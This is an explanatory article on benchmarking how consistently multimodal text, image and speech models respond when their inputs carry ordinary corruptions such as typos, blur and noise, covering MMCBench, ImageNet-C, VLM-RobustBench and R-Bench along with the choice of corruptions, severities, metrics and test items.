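# Testing the self-consistency of multimodal models when their inputs are corrupted

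## What is being tested, and the three meanings of consistency

A large multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one of text, images and speech. Such a model may draw a picture from a written description, describe a photograph, read a sentence aloud or transcribe a recording. The inputs it meets in use are often damaged: people mistype, cameras shake, phones compress sound. A test of self-consistency under corruption measures how far the model's output keeps its meaning when damage of this ordinary kind reaches the input. (Self-consistency is also the name of an unrelated decoding method, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers.)

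One caption begins "The band, including one man in black jacket and two women" and places the group beside blue corrugated walls. Typing errors can turn "women standing" into "Qomen zranding", missing letters can turn "band" into "bad" and "blue" into "blu", and swapping similar-sounding words can give "Banned" and "Blew". Most readers would still understand the scene, but an image generator might leave out the women, paint the walls another colour or draw no band at all. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows errors of this kind in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which dropped a tree from its pictures after small changes to the wording of the prompt. Models that convert images to text also make errors. When an image of a tabby kitten was corrupted with noise, blur or pixelation, the captioning model BLIP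 described the kitten as a woman or a dog.

### MMCBench and its four tasks

The band caption and its misspellings come from MMCBench (MultiModal Corruption Benchmark), which Zhang, Pang and colleagues, most of them at Sea AI Lab, introduced in January 2024 in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*. Earlier benchmarks had measured how much a model's task performance fell on damaged inputs, or how easily an attacker could manipulate the model. The group wanted to measure how consistent a model's output is when ordinary damage affects its input, and to cover speech as well as images.

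MMCBench has four tasks, each converting one kind of content to another. In text-to-image generation, the model makes an image from a caption. In image-to-text generation, it writes a caption for an image, and instruction-following models all get the same prompt, to describe the image in as much detail as possible. Text-to-speech models read a sentence aloud, and speech-to-text models transcribe a recording.

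| Task | Input that receives the damage | Types of corruption | Models | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | Caption | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Image-to-text | Image | 29 | 39 | 58 |
| Text-to-speech | Sentence | 23 | 14 | 15 |
| Speech-to-text | Recording | 16 | 41 | 47 |

The benchmark covers more than 100 models and more than 150 checkpoints. A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights, and some models have several. The benchmark uses "large multimodal model" loosely, since its list includes older captioners and speech recognisers that contain no large language model. All the models date from early 2024 or before, so the rankings describe a past generation. Model design has also changed since then. In audio, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from separate systems for single jobs, such as speech recognition, to unified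 models that handle sound and language together. The test procedure also works on these newer models, and the *MMCBench* code page links to the corrupted data needed to rerun it.

### Common corruptions, attacks and other shifts

A common corruption is ordinary damage to an input that nobody designed to fool the model. The usual contrast is with an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for the change that will do a particular model the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in mathematical form. Let *f* be an image classifier, *x* an image and *y* its correct label. Corruption robustness is an average over a set *C* of corruptions *c*:

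$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every small change δ within a budget *b*:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

The average is a guide to what a user can expect on a foggy day. The minimum matters when someone is trying to break the system, and it can be low even when the average is good. The two are partly related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks made classifiers noticeably steadier under common perturbations, even though attackers had already learned to get around it.

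Both kinds of damage are related to the broader idea of distribution shift, meaning that the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from. Qiu and colleagues count corruptions as synthetic distribution shifts, attractive because they are precisely defined and easy to apply. Zhang and colleagues instead list common corruptions, adversarial robustness and distribution-shift robustness as separate dimensions, and reserve the last for images that differ greatly from the training data. The separation is useful for testing self-consistency. A tester can run the model on a blurred photograph and its clean original, then compare the outputs. A painting of a dog is also a shift for a model that learned from photographs, but it has no undamaged original to compare against.

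Most later tests follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset for object recognition. They chose 15 types of corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) and applied each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 conditions. They fixed these conditions in advance to keep researchers from changing the criteria or selecting flattering results, and asked researchers not to train on the corruptions used in the test.

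A test needs a clean baseline, the same model's score on undamaged inputs, to separate robustness from general accuracy. In an early study, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50's error rates on corrupted images averaged about 77% of those of AlexNet, an older classifier. But ResNet-50 was also more accurate on clean images, mislabelling 23.9% of them against AlexNet's 43.5%, and this explained most of its advantage. When they measured how far each network fell from its own clean performance, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

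Speech researchers had worked this way for longer. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that speech research had concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind because these problems were common and unsolved, and that it had noisy test sets as early as 2000.

Qiu and colleagues extended the ImageNet-C approach to models that combine images and text, in a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues call MMRobustness. They tested 12 models on five tasks, including captioning and text-to-image generation, with 17 types of image corruption and 16 types of text corruption, most of them at five severities. The models were more sensitive to corrupted images than to corrupted text. Zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption, and changes to single characters did more harm than changes to words or whole sentences. The benchmark did not include speech. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests newer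 models, reports that most mild corruptions changed accuracy on one question-answering test by a point or less, while a few lowered it by as much as 10.8 percentage points.

### How a computer judges that two things mean the same

A tester can check whether a classifier's label is right. A generated picture of a band can't be marked right or wrong in the same way, so the tester needs a graded measure of how close two items are in meaning. Most of the tests discussed here compute this measure from embeddings.

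An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word, a sentence, an image or a sound. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a toy example in which each word's list contains the number of times "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. "Cherry" is (442, 8, 2), "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). Modern systems learn the numbers from data instead of counting neighbouring words, and a single number usually has no clear interpretation.

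Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" score 0.018. Frequent words have larger counts, and dividing by length corrects for this. "Information" has roughly twice the counts of "digital" in the "data" and "computer" columns, but that difference in scale doesn't affect the cosine.

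Comparing a caption with a picture also requires their embeddings to be in the same space. OpenAI's CLIP provides such a space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* false pairings. A batch of four pairs would have 4 true pairs and 12 false pairings. The actual batches held 32,768 pairs, so each had more than a billion false pairings.

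CLIP's cosines between images and captions occupy a narrow range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which proposed CLIP as an automatic judge of captions, generally found values from about 0 to about 0.4. It multiplies them by 2.5 to stretch the scale, so that a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. A reader who expects good matches to score near 1 will therefore misread the raw figures. It is also unsafe to compare a caption-to-image cosine with an image-to-image cosine, which can be much higher for reasons unrelated to robustness.

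Word error rate, an older measure for transcripts, compares words instead of meanings. It counts the substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the correct transcript into the recogniser's version, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives the example of a 13-word telephone utterance with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

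This count weights every word equally. In the band caption, which has 17 words, transcribing "blue" as "green" adds 1/17, or about 5.9%, to the error rate, and so does transcribing "and" as "an". MMCBench instead scores transcripts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A good embedding should change more when the colour is wrong, but it may change too little for small errors that matter to a user of the transcript.

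### Three questions that share a word

Researchers use "consistency" for at least three different measurements. The band caption can illustrate all of them.

**Does the output still match the clean input?** The tester gives the model the misspelt caption and compares the resulting picture with the original caption. This gives the input-output score, which MMCBench calls cross-modality consistency because it compares a text with an image.

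**Does the output match what the same model produces from the clean input?** The model draws one picture from the correct caption and another from the misspelt caption, and the tester compares the two pictures. This is the output-only score, which MMCBench calls uni-modality consistency. Hendrycks and Dietterich did something similar earlier with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. They counted how often a classifier's prediction changed when an image was slightly altered, regardless of whether either prediction was correct.

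**Cross-modal agreement** means that a model gives the same answer when the same content arrives in another form. For example, someone might ask how many women are in a band, giving the caption once as typed text, once as an image of the printed words and once as a recording. This agreement can be tested without corrupting the inputs. *XModBench* (2025), which tests it across text, images and audio, defines it as stable predictions "regardless of input modality". *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) and *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) both treat such disagreement as a continuing problem.

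"Cross-modality consistency" in MMCBench and "cross-modal consistency" in XModBench are different measurements, despite their similar names. MMCBench provides the input-output and output-only scores. It never compares a model's text, image and speech answers with one another, so a high rank in its tables is not evidence of cross-modal agreement.

The input-output and output-only scores can also diverge. A generator that draws the same grey wall for every prompt gets a perfect output-only score, because its two pictures are identical, but a very low input-output score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model which reliably writes poor captions can still look consistent. Conversely, a generator might produce a stage photograph for the correct caption and a street scene for the misspelt one, both showing one man in a black jacket, two women and blue walls. Each picture fits the caption,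 but the two differ from each other, so the output-only score falls even though neither picture omits anything in the caption.

It is therefore better to have both scores, and Zhang and colleagues report both for the two image tasks. For speech they rely mainly on the output-only score. They first tried a model that compares sound directly with text, but it was trained mostly on audio other than speech, and they judged its scores unrepresentative.

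### Why do without human labels?

Neither MMCBench score requires a person to write a correct answer, which saves a lot of work when evaluating generated content. Hessel and colleagues note that human reference captions are expensive to collect, and that even several per image are often too few. Measures that count words shared with the references give a good caption a lower score if it uses words the annotators didn't choose. The problem is worse for text-to-image generation, because countless different pictures would fit the band caption and no annotator could supply them all.

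An automatic judge is also fast. Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. MMCBench applies 23 corruptions to 1,000 selected captions, which gives 23,000 pictures for each model at one severity. Scoring them at that rate would take about six minutes, although Zhang and colleagues use a larger and presumably slower version of CLIP, and producing the pictures takes far longer than scoring them. Because no answer key is needed, a tester can also draw items from very large collections or use inputs from an application's own users.

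A consistency test does not directly check correctness. Suppose a captioner calls the black jacket red in a clean photograph of the band, and calls it red again when the photograph is blurred. The model is consistent about the colour, so the output-only score cannot detect the mistake. The input-output score compares the caption with the photograph, so it may detect the mistake, but only if CLIP can recognise that the colour is wrong.

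## Choosing the corruptions and setting their strength

A consistency test begins with choosing which corruptions to apply to the inputs and how strong to make them. Both choices affect the result. Most current models will look stable if the test uses only mild noise and compression, but all of them will look fragile if the corruptions destroy the content.

### What MMCBench does to its inputs

Zhang and colleagues drew up separate lists of corruptions for text, images and speech, mostly from functions in existing software libraries. They used the text list for both text-to-image generation and text-to-speech.

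| Input | Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters (11) | Misreadings by scanning software; slips on the keyboard; letters inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped at random; random capitals; doubled letters; digits for letters; stray spaces; look-alike characters |
| Text | Words (8) | Synonyms; words deleted, swapped or inserted at random; misspellings; abbreviations; foreign words; similar-sounding words |
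| Text | Sentences (4) | Added links and user names; translation into another language and back; change of style; paraphrase |
| Image | Noise (4) | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise |
| Image | Blur (5) | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur |
| Image | Weather (3) | Snow, frost, fog |
| Image | Digital (7) | Changes of brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation; pixelation; JPEG compression; spatter |
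| Image | Occlusion (3) | Cutout, coarse dropout, salt and pepper |
| Image | Geometric (5) | Scaling, rotation, shear, local stretching, jigsaw |
| Image | Edge (1) | Canny edge extraction |
| Speech | Noise (3) | Two kinds of Gaussian noise; short everyday sounds |
| Speech | Filtering (2) | Band-pass and low-pass filters |
| Speech | Distortion (3) | Clipping, tanh distortion, MP3 compression |
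| Speech | Speed (4) | Fast and slow resampling; fast and slow time stretching |
| Speech | Pitch and volume (2) | Pitch shift; a change of volume partway through |
| Speech | Repetition and masking (2) | A repeated stretch; a silenced stretch |

Most character-level changes imitate scanning or typing errors. In the band caption, simulated scanning errors turn "including" into "inclodin", and replacing letters with digits turns "women" into "3o33n". Swapping in look-alike characters leaves the caption looking the same to a person, but some letters now have different computer codes, and a model may treat them as different letters. At the word level, abbreviation produces "blk jacket" and language mixing produces "jaqueta". One sentence-level corruption inserts a web link between "corrugated" and "walls", as might happen in a hurried social media post.

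Among the image corruptions, shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels to look like frosted glass, and zoom blur smears the picture outwards from its centre. Spatter imitates drops on the lens. Cutout blanks out a patch, jigsaw cuts the picture into tiles and rearranges them, and Canny edge extraction keeps only the outlines.

Zhang and colleagues count 29 image corruptions but list only 28. The missing one is probably elastic transform, which warps the image. It is one of the 15 original ImageNet-C corruptions, and the other 14 are on the list. The group also used all 15 to select their test images. Anyone who reruns the benchmark should confirm this in the code or the released image files.

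Time stretching changes the speed of speech but keeps its pitch, while resampling changes both, like a tape playing at the wrong speed. The list omits reverberation, the echo of a room, even though it affects almost all speech picked up by a device several feet away.

Other benchmarks have longer lists, such as the 40 types that Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) use in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. A longer list doesn't necessarily cover more, because four kinds of random noise may expose much the same weakness. It is better to start from the kinds of damage that occur in the intended use. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) did this for medical images. For microscope slides, they included stain deposits and air bubbles, which a general-purpose list would have missed, as well as the blur and colour changes that different scanners introduce. For photographs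 of skin, they included black corners.

### The corruption must leave the meaning intact

Both MMCBench scores are valid only if a good output for the corrupted input has the same meaning as a good output for the clean one. If the corruption changes the meaning, a model that follows the corrupted input faithfully loses points.

MMCBench's own synonym replacement breaks this rule. In the band caption, it turns "including one man" into "admit unmatchable homo" and "two women standing" into "deuce char brook". Each substitute is a synonym for some sense of the original word, but not the sense used in the caption. To brook something is to stand it, a char is a woman who cleans, and *Homo* is the genus to which man belongs. An image generator given the corrupted caption therefore hasn't made a mistake if it leaves out the two women.

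Several other text corruptions have milder forms of the problem. The change of style moves the band into the street and puts the women "in blue corrugated walls". Swapping similar-sounding words replaces "two" with "Thuy", and random deletion removes "and two", so both lose the number of women. The printed example of doubled letters stops after "jacket" and omits the women and the walls, so either the corruption or the typesetting cut the caption short.

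Good paraphrases, by contrast, don't damage the input in any ordinary sense. Translating the caption into another language and back adds the word "iron" to the description of the walls and otherwise changes almost nothing. This is a useful test of whether a model depends on exact wording, but a tester should report the results separately from those for typing errors.

Some image corruptions also remove information. Canny edge extraction reduces a photograph of the band to outlines, which don't show that the jacket is black or the walls are blue. Jigsaw keeps most of the colours but loses the arrangement, so the image no longer shows who stands next to whom. Cutout may remove a bit of empty wall or the only man in the picture, depending on which region it masks.

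Flipping an image or inverting its colours can change the correct answer to a question about it. For example, a question about what is on the left has a different answer in a mirror image. *VLM-RobustBench* includes flips and colour inversion among its seven changes that have no strength setting, but it keeps the same answer key after each change. On its more visual question set, turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points on average, inverting the colours by 10.1 and flipping left to right by 6.9. *VLM-RobustBench* plausibly interprets the first figure as a sign that models have strong expectations about which way up things are. However, some of the lost points may belong to models that described the altered image correctly.

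In speech, masking is the clearest case of a corruption that removes information, because it overwrites the speech itself. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) distinguish noise and reverberation, which degrade a recording but keep its timing, from silence and masking, which they describe as removing acoustic information. The distinction is useful, but inserted silence seems misclassified. They report adding it at a random point in the recording, so all the words should still be there.

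When a corruption removes words entirely, even a correct transcript is suspect. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced spoken numbers in recordings and checked whether 11 open speech recognisers still transcribed them. They chose numbers because these are usually hard to guess from context. If the "50" in a sentence about "50 international US experts" is silenced, a recogniser should rarely produce that exact figure. Yet on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, the top models recovered about 40% of the missing numbers. Several models did slightly better on the public test sets than on comparable recordings made after their training, which suggests that they had learned cues specific to those tests.

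This is a problem for a consistency test because a recogniser that fills in the silenced number gets a perfect output-only score, while one that leaves a gap where the audio is silent loses points. Adding noise to a well-known test set may not solve the problem either. Lebryk and colleagues found that some models still reproduced errors from the official transcripts even with added noise and reverberation.

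A simple check before the main run will catch most of these cases. The tester shows a sample of corrupted items to people who haven't seen the originals and asks them for specific facts, such as how many women are in the band and what colour the walls are. If most of them can recover the facts, the corruption passes at that strength. If they can't, the tester can lower the strength, drop the corruption, or keep it as a separate test of how models behave when information is missing. On a large set, a strong model can replace the human readers. The tester should ask it for details that are hard to guess, for the reason illustrated by the silenced numbers.

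*R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a human comparison that can serve as such a check. Five people looked at examples of every corruption and then answered questions about corrupted images. Without the highest and lowest scorers, the average scores were 0.671 out of 1 for weak corruptions, 0.670 for medium ones and 0.672 for strong ones. People with some practice could evidently still recover the answers. The similar scores are strange, because Li and colleagues define strong corruption as severe enough to mislead people, for instance about how many people are in a picture. Either the strong corruptions were milder than the definition requires, or many of the questions were about things the damage hadn't affected.

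### Severity in VLM-RobustBench

Once a corruption passes this check, the tester has to decide how strongly to apply it. MMCBench uses two levels, light and heavy, while ImageNet-C uses five. VLM-RobustBench, which appeared in March 2026, gives good reason to doubt both that a higher level on such scales is harder for the model and that two corruptions at the same level are about equally hard.

The benchmark has 49 types of image change. Of these, 42 come in low, middle and high strengths and seven have no strength levels, for a total of 133 settings. The types include the usual noise, blur and weather, as well as changes common on the web, such as watermarks, borders and overlaid text. The team tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover the nine that answered without reasoning at length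 first.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from two existing tests. MMBench asks mainly about what is visible in a picture, and the team took a sample of 869 of its 4,329 questions. MMMU-Pro has harder questions from university subjects, with ten options each, and the sample was 532 out of 2,658. In both cases the sample kept the original mix of categories. The basic measure is the loss of accuracy for corruption *k* at severity *s*:

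$$\Delta_{k,s}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{k,s}$$

The table gives this loss on MMBench for two of the model families, in percentage points, at low, middle and high severity.

| Corruption | Setting (low / middle / high) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | Scale 1.5 / 3 / 6 | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | Deformation 30 / 80 / 180 | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
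| Glass blur | Blur width 0.5 / 0.9 / 1.3 | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Pixelation | Scale 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Shot noise | Scale 25 / 10 / 5 | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 80 / 50 / 20 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Weak glass blur, which many people would hardly notice, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while strong JPEG compression, which leaves obvious blocks in a picture, lowered them by well under a point. The largest single drop was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under the strongest upsampling. Elastic distortion lowered scores by up to 28.8 points.

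The team highlights the contrast between weak glass blur and a strong reduction in brightness, which left the image at a tenth of its original brightness but caused an average loss of only 1.6 points. The 1.6 figure needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, which lists a 4.0-point loss from reduced brightness for the Qwen3-VL family alone. Even a 4.0-point loss is about half the loss from weak glass blur.

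Glass blur is stranger still, because it did the most harm at its lowest setting. Glass blur both shuffles pixels and smooths them, but the parameter list gives only the width of the smoothing. If the amount of shuffling stayed the same, a wider blur would have smoothed away some of the jumble and made the "high" version easier to read. This is a guess, but a tester could check it in a few minutes by looking at the images.

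More generally, the team counted how often a corruption lowered a model's score more at one level than at the next level up. This happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a difference of one question counts as a reversal and most weak corruptions have almost no effect, so their order is partly chance. A different sample of 532 questions might also put the levels in a different order. The team argues that the reversals can't be sampling noise because each corrupted image is fixed, but that only guarantees the same result on a second run with the same questions.

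Any corruption also has less room to lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can answer many questions from the text or by guessing (the benchmark's "relative corruption error" adjusts for this). Longer reasoning did not protect models much. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate than the direct version on clean MMMU-Pro questions, at 50.0% against 35.2%, but it lost 23.1 points under the strongest upsampling, while the direct version lost 8.9.

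Of the 378 combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, only two lowered the score by more than ten points at low severity, and 38 did at high severity. A tester who picks five of these corruptions could easily miss all the ones that cause such large drops.

### Why equal labels don't mean equal difficulty

The simplest reason that strengths are hard to compare across corruptions is that the settings have different units. Rotation is in degrees, blur is in pixels and JPEG quality is a number between 0 and 100, so there is no direct way to match 30 degrees of rotation to a JPEG quality of 20. VLM-RobustBench orders each corruption's levels so that the images look progressively worse, but this doesn't put different corruptions on a common scale.

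Image damage also affects models differently than it affects people. The Edinburgh team suggests this is because of how current models process images. Most divide the picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Darkening changes all the pixels in a patch together but keeps their arrangement, while warping or shuffling disturbs the arrangement. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it directly.

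Labels from different benchmarks are even less comparable. R-Bench defines its levels by human perception, and at the lowest level people can just tell that something has changed. AIBench's *M-VQA*, the dataset for a 2026 challenge on answering questions about distorted images, has five levels numbered from 4 to 8. It applies 30 types of distortion to 400 images and contains 12,000 distorted images, or one level for each pairing of image and distortion. Level 5 in M-VQA has no fixed relation to level 5 in ImageNet-C, where 5 is the maximum.

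Speech has the advantage that engineers already share physical units for measuring how corrupted it is. Ginjala and colleagues set noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, at 20, 10 and 0 decibels, where 0 means that the noise is as powerful as the speech. They set reverberation by how long a sound takes to die away, up to one second, and masked 10, 20 or 30% of the recording. The strongest settings still differed widely in difficulty. On recordings of people reading set sentences, the recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a word error rate of 4.7% on clean speech, 5.0% with the most reverberation, 7.4% with the most noise and 33.9% with the most masking.

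The last figure looks worse than it is, because most of the rise comes from the speech the testers removed. If 30% of the recording is silenced, even a perfectly faithful recogniser should miss about 30% of the words. An average over the four kinds of damage would mostly measure the masking.

A tester should record the actual setting as well as the label ("JPEG quality 20", not only "high") and try each corruption on a small sample before the main run. If every model is unaffected at the highest level, or fails completely at the lowest, the range is wrong. The test should also include weak settings, because users send slightly blurred pictures far more often than ruined ones, and glass blur did the most harm at its weak setting.

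### Simulated damage and the real thing

Software simulates almost all of these corruptions by altering a clean file. This is easy to do and guarantees that the clean and corrupted versions differ only in the corruption, but the simulation may not resemble the real thing. VLM-RobustBench, for example, controls fog by its opacity, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

R-Bench can help identify what a list of simulated corruptions leaves out. Li and colleagues divide an image's path from the scene to the model into seven steps, with 33 corruptions in all.

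| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Scene | The subject moves; the light is glaring or very dim; an obstacle is in the way |
| 2. Camera | The lens is fogged, obstructed or shaking; its resolution is too low |
| 3. Conversion to digital form | Circuits add noise of several kinds; an unstable clock shifts pixels |
| 4. Encoding | JPEG, JPEG2000 or WebP compression discards detail; similar colours merge |
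| 5. Transmission | Blocks of the image go missing, repeat or change places |
| 6. Decoding | The receiver gets the brightness or saturation wrong |
| 7. Enhancement | Attempts at repair smooth, sharpen or discolour the image, or add artefacts of their own |

Software can imitate the last five steps well because they take place inside machines. For the first two, Li and colleagues mounted a camera on a small wheeled robot and drove it around rooms, streets and garages. At each place they took a clean photograph, then a second one of the same scene with the lens obstructed or the camera shaking. They took the second as quickly as possible because any other change between the two photographs would spoil the comparison.

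Most of the models did worst on the scene and camera steps. Li and colleagues suggest this is because developers had trained them on simulated damage but rarely on real damage. However, the re-shot scenes needed their own photographs and questions, and the models may have done worse because these were harder. The human participants also scored lowest on these two steps, at 0.625 and 0.602, compared with 0.663 to 0.713 on the others.

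Speech researchers often combine real noise with artificial mixing. Ginjala and colleagues, for example, mixed clean speech with noise from a public collection of recordings and added echoes from a database of room acoustics. Such mixtures still lack some of what happens in a noisy room, where people raise their voices and turn their heads.

A sensible plan is to simulate most of the corruptions and capture a few dozen real pairs as a check. If the models that handle simulated blur well also handle blur from a shaken camera well, the simulation is probably good enough for comparing models.

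### Random seeds, combinations and resizing

Many corruptions depend on chance. Random deletion happened to remove "and two" from the band caption, and on another run it might have removed only "The". If two models get different versions, one of them may simply have had better luck. The usual solution is to fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. VLM-RobustBench gives item *i* the seed

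$$s_i=(1234\times 1000003+i)\bmod 2^{32}$$

so that every model sees exactly the same damage to a given picture, while different pictures get different damage. The documentation of imgaug, one of the image libraries that MMCBench uses, shows how to pass a severity and a seed to each ImageNet-C corruption.

Using ready-made corrupted data is safer still. The *MMCBench* data page has four files of corrupted images, each between 5.6 and 6.3 gigabytes, covering light and heavy corruption of each of two image sets. Using such files also protects against software updates, since a new version of a library can produce a slightly different blur from the same seed.

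A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but the result still comes from a single draw. Corruptions such as deletion, cutout and masking can remove a key word or object by chance, so it is worth running them with several seeds to see how much the score varies.

MMCBench and VLM-RobustBench both apply one corruption at a time. This makes the results easy to interpret, because a fall in the score has only one possible cause. Real damage tends to accumulate, however. A photograph taken in a dim room is noisy, the phone smooths away the noise, and a messaging service then compresses what is left. Testing every combination is impractical, since 29 corruptions form 406 pairs, or 812 if the order matters, and it often does: blurring a noisy picture removes much of the noise, while adding noise to a blurred picture leaves all of it. A tester can instead run the single corruptions first and then add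 a few realistic chains, in the order of R-Bench's seven steps. (Damaging a picture and the accompanying question at once is a separate kind of combination.)

Finally, most image models resize a picture before processing it, which can change the strength of a corruption. Shrinking a large photograph to a fraction of its width almost removes a blur two pixels wide, so the model seems robust to a corruption that barely reached it. The same blur on a small picture may hide a face. MMCBench avoids part of this problem by keeping all images for captioning at 384 by 384 pixels, although a model may still resize them.

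Resizing may also explain the most dramatic result in VLM-RobustBench, a loss of 30 points when images are enlarged. The loss is surprising because enlarging an image doesn't in itself remove anything from it. The paper attributes the loss to artefacts that appear when software fills in the extra pixels. But a model that receives a picture many times its usual size may also shrink it again or cut it up differently, and the published results don't separate the two causes.

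Corruptions of text and sound can also have no effect. CLIP's text encoder, which several image generators use to read their prompts, converts everything to lower case, so random capitals don't affect those generators. A recording at 16 kHz, the rate that MMCBench uses, contains nothing above 8 kHz, so a filter that cuts only higher frequencies leaves it unchanged. Testers can catch these problems by saving a few inputs after the model's own preprocessing and looking at them or listening to them. They can also run the clean input through every step of the corruption software with the strength at zero. If the score still falls, the cause is the file conversion or the resizing, and the tester should fix that before measuring anything else.

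## Selecting the test items

After choosing the corruptions, a tester needs captions, images or recordings to apply them to. A random sample is the simplest choice, but for many items, corruption hardly changes a model's answers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions about images, using 19 types of corruption at five strengths. For 2,250 of the questions, at least one model never changed its answer as any of the corruptions grew stronger. Such items take as much computation to run as any others but do little to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one.

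Testing every available item is impractical. MMCBench starts from 10 million captions, and applying 23 corruptions to each would require every image generator to produce 230 million images, even at a single corruption strength. Benchmarks therefore often select a small set of items that react strongly to corruption. But results on such a set describe unusual items, and the selection method can disadvantage particular models.

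### How MMCBench picks its items

The captions come from LAION-COCO, a public collection of 600 million machine-written captions. *LAION COCO* (Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues, 2022) explains that the captioning model BLIP wrote 40 captions for each web image, two versions of CLIP picked the best one, and a small language model corrected the grammar. People who rated a sample gave these captions an average of 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for captions written by humans.

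Zhang and colleagues drew 10 million of the captions at random and gave each a selection score:

$$S = 6I + R + D + N$$

Here *I*, the inconsistency, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a caption *t* and its 23 heavily corrupted versions *c<sub>j</sub>(t)*:

$$I = 1-\frac{1}{23}\sum_{j=1}^{23}\cos\big(e(t),\,e(c_j(t))\big)$$

The function *e* is the sentence encoder Sentence-T5, which turns each version into an embedding. *R* is a readability score, which presumably rises as the text gets harder. *D* is the depth of the caption's parse tree, a diagram of how its phrases nest inside one another. *N* is the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives, a measure of how much the caption describes. Zhang and colleagues rescaled *R*, *D* and *N* to run from 0 to 1.

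Two invented captions with invented values illustrate the formula. The first is "A red kettle on a stove", and the second is "Three hikers carrying bright orange packs cross a wooden bridge above a shallow river".

| Caption | *I* | 6*I* | *R* | *D* | *N* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| Hikers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

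The hikers caption ranks above the kettle caption, even though corruption changes the kettle caption twice as much. The kettle caption would need an inconsistency of about 0.29 for the two to rank equally.

Inconsistency may not dominate the score, despite its weight of 6. A sentence and its misspelt version usually have similar embeddings, so *I* stays small. In MMCBench's text-to-speech results, which use the same encoder, the best model averages a cosine of about 0.88 under heavy corruption. If captions behave similarly, *I* is typically about 0.12 and adds about 0.7 to the score, while the other three terms together can add up to 3. The formula may therefore select long, elaborate captions more than fragile ones.

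The captions with the highest scores in the first attempt also mostly described diagrams, charts or posters, so Zhang and colleagues kept the top 10,000 captions and then took the 1,000 with the highest aesthetic scores. The aesthetic score comes from a small model that predicts how much people will like a picture. LAION, the group behind the image collections, built the first version of this model by fitting a linear model to the CLIP embeddings of 5,000 rated images, and MMCBench uses an improved successor. The score is based on the picture that belongs to the caption and doesn't take corruption into account.

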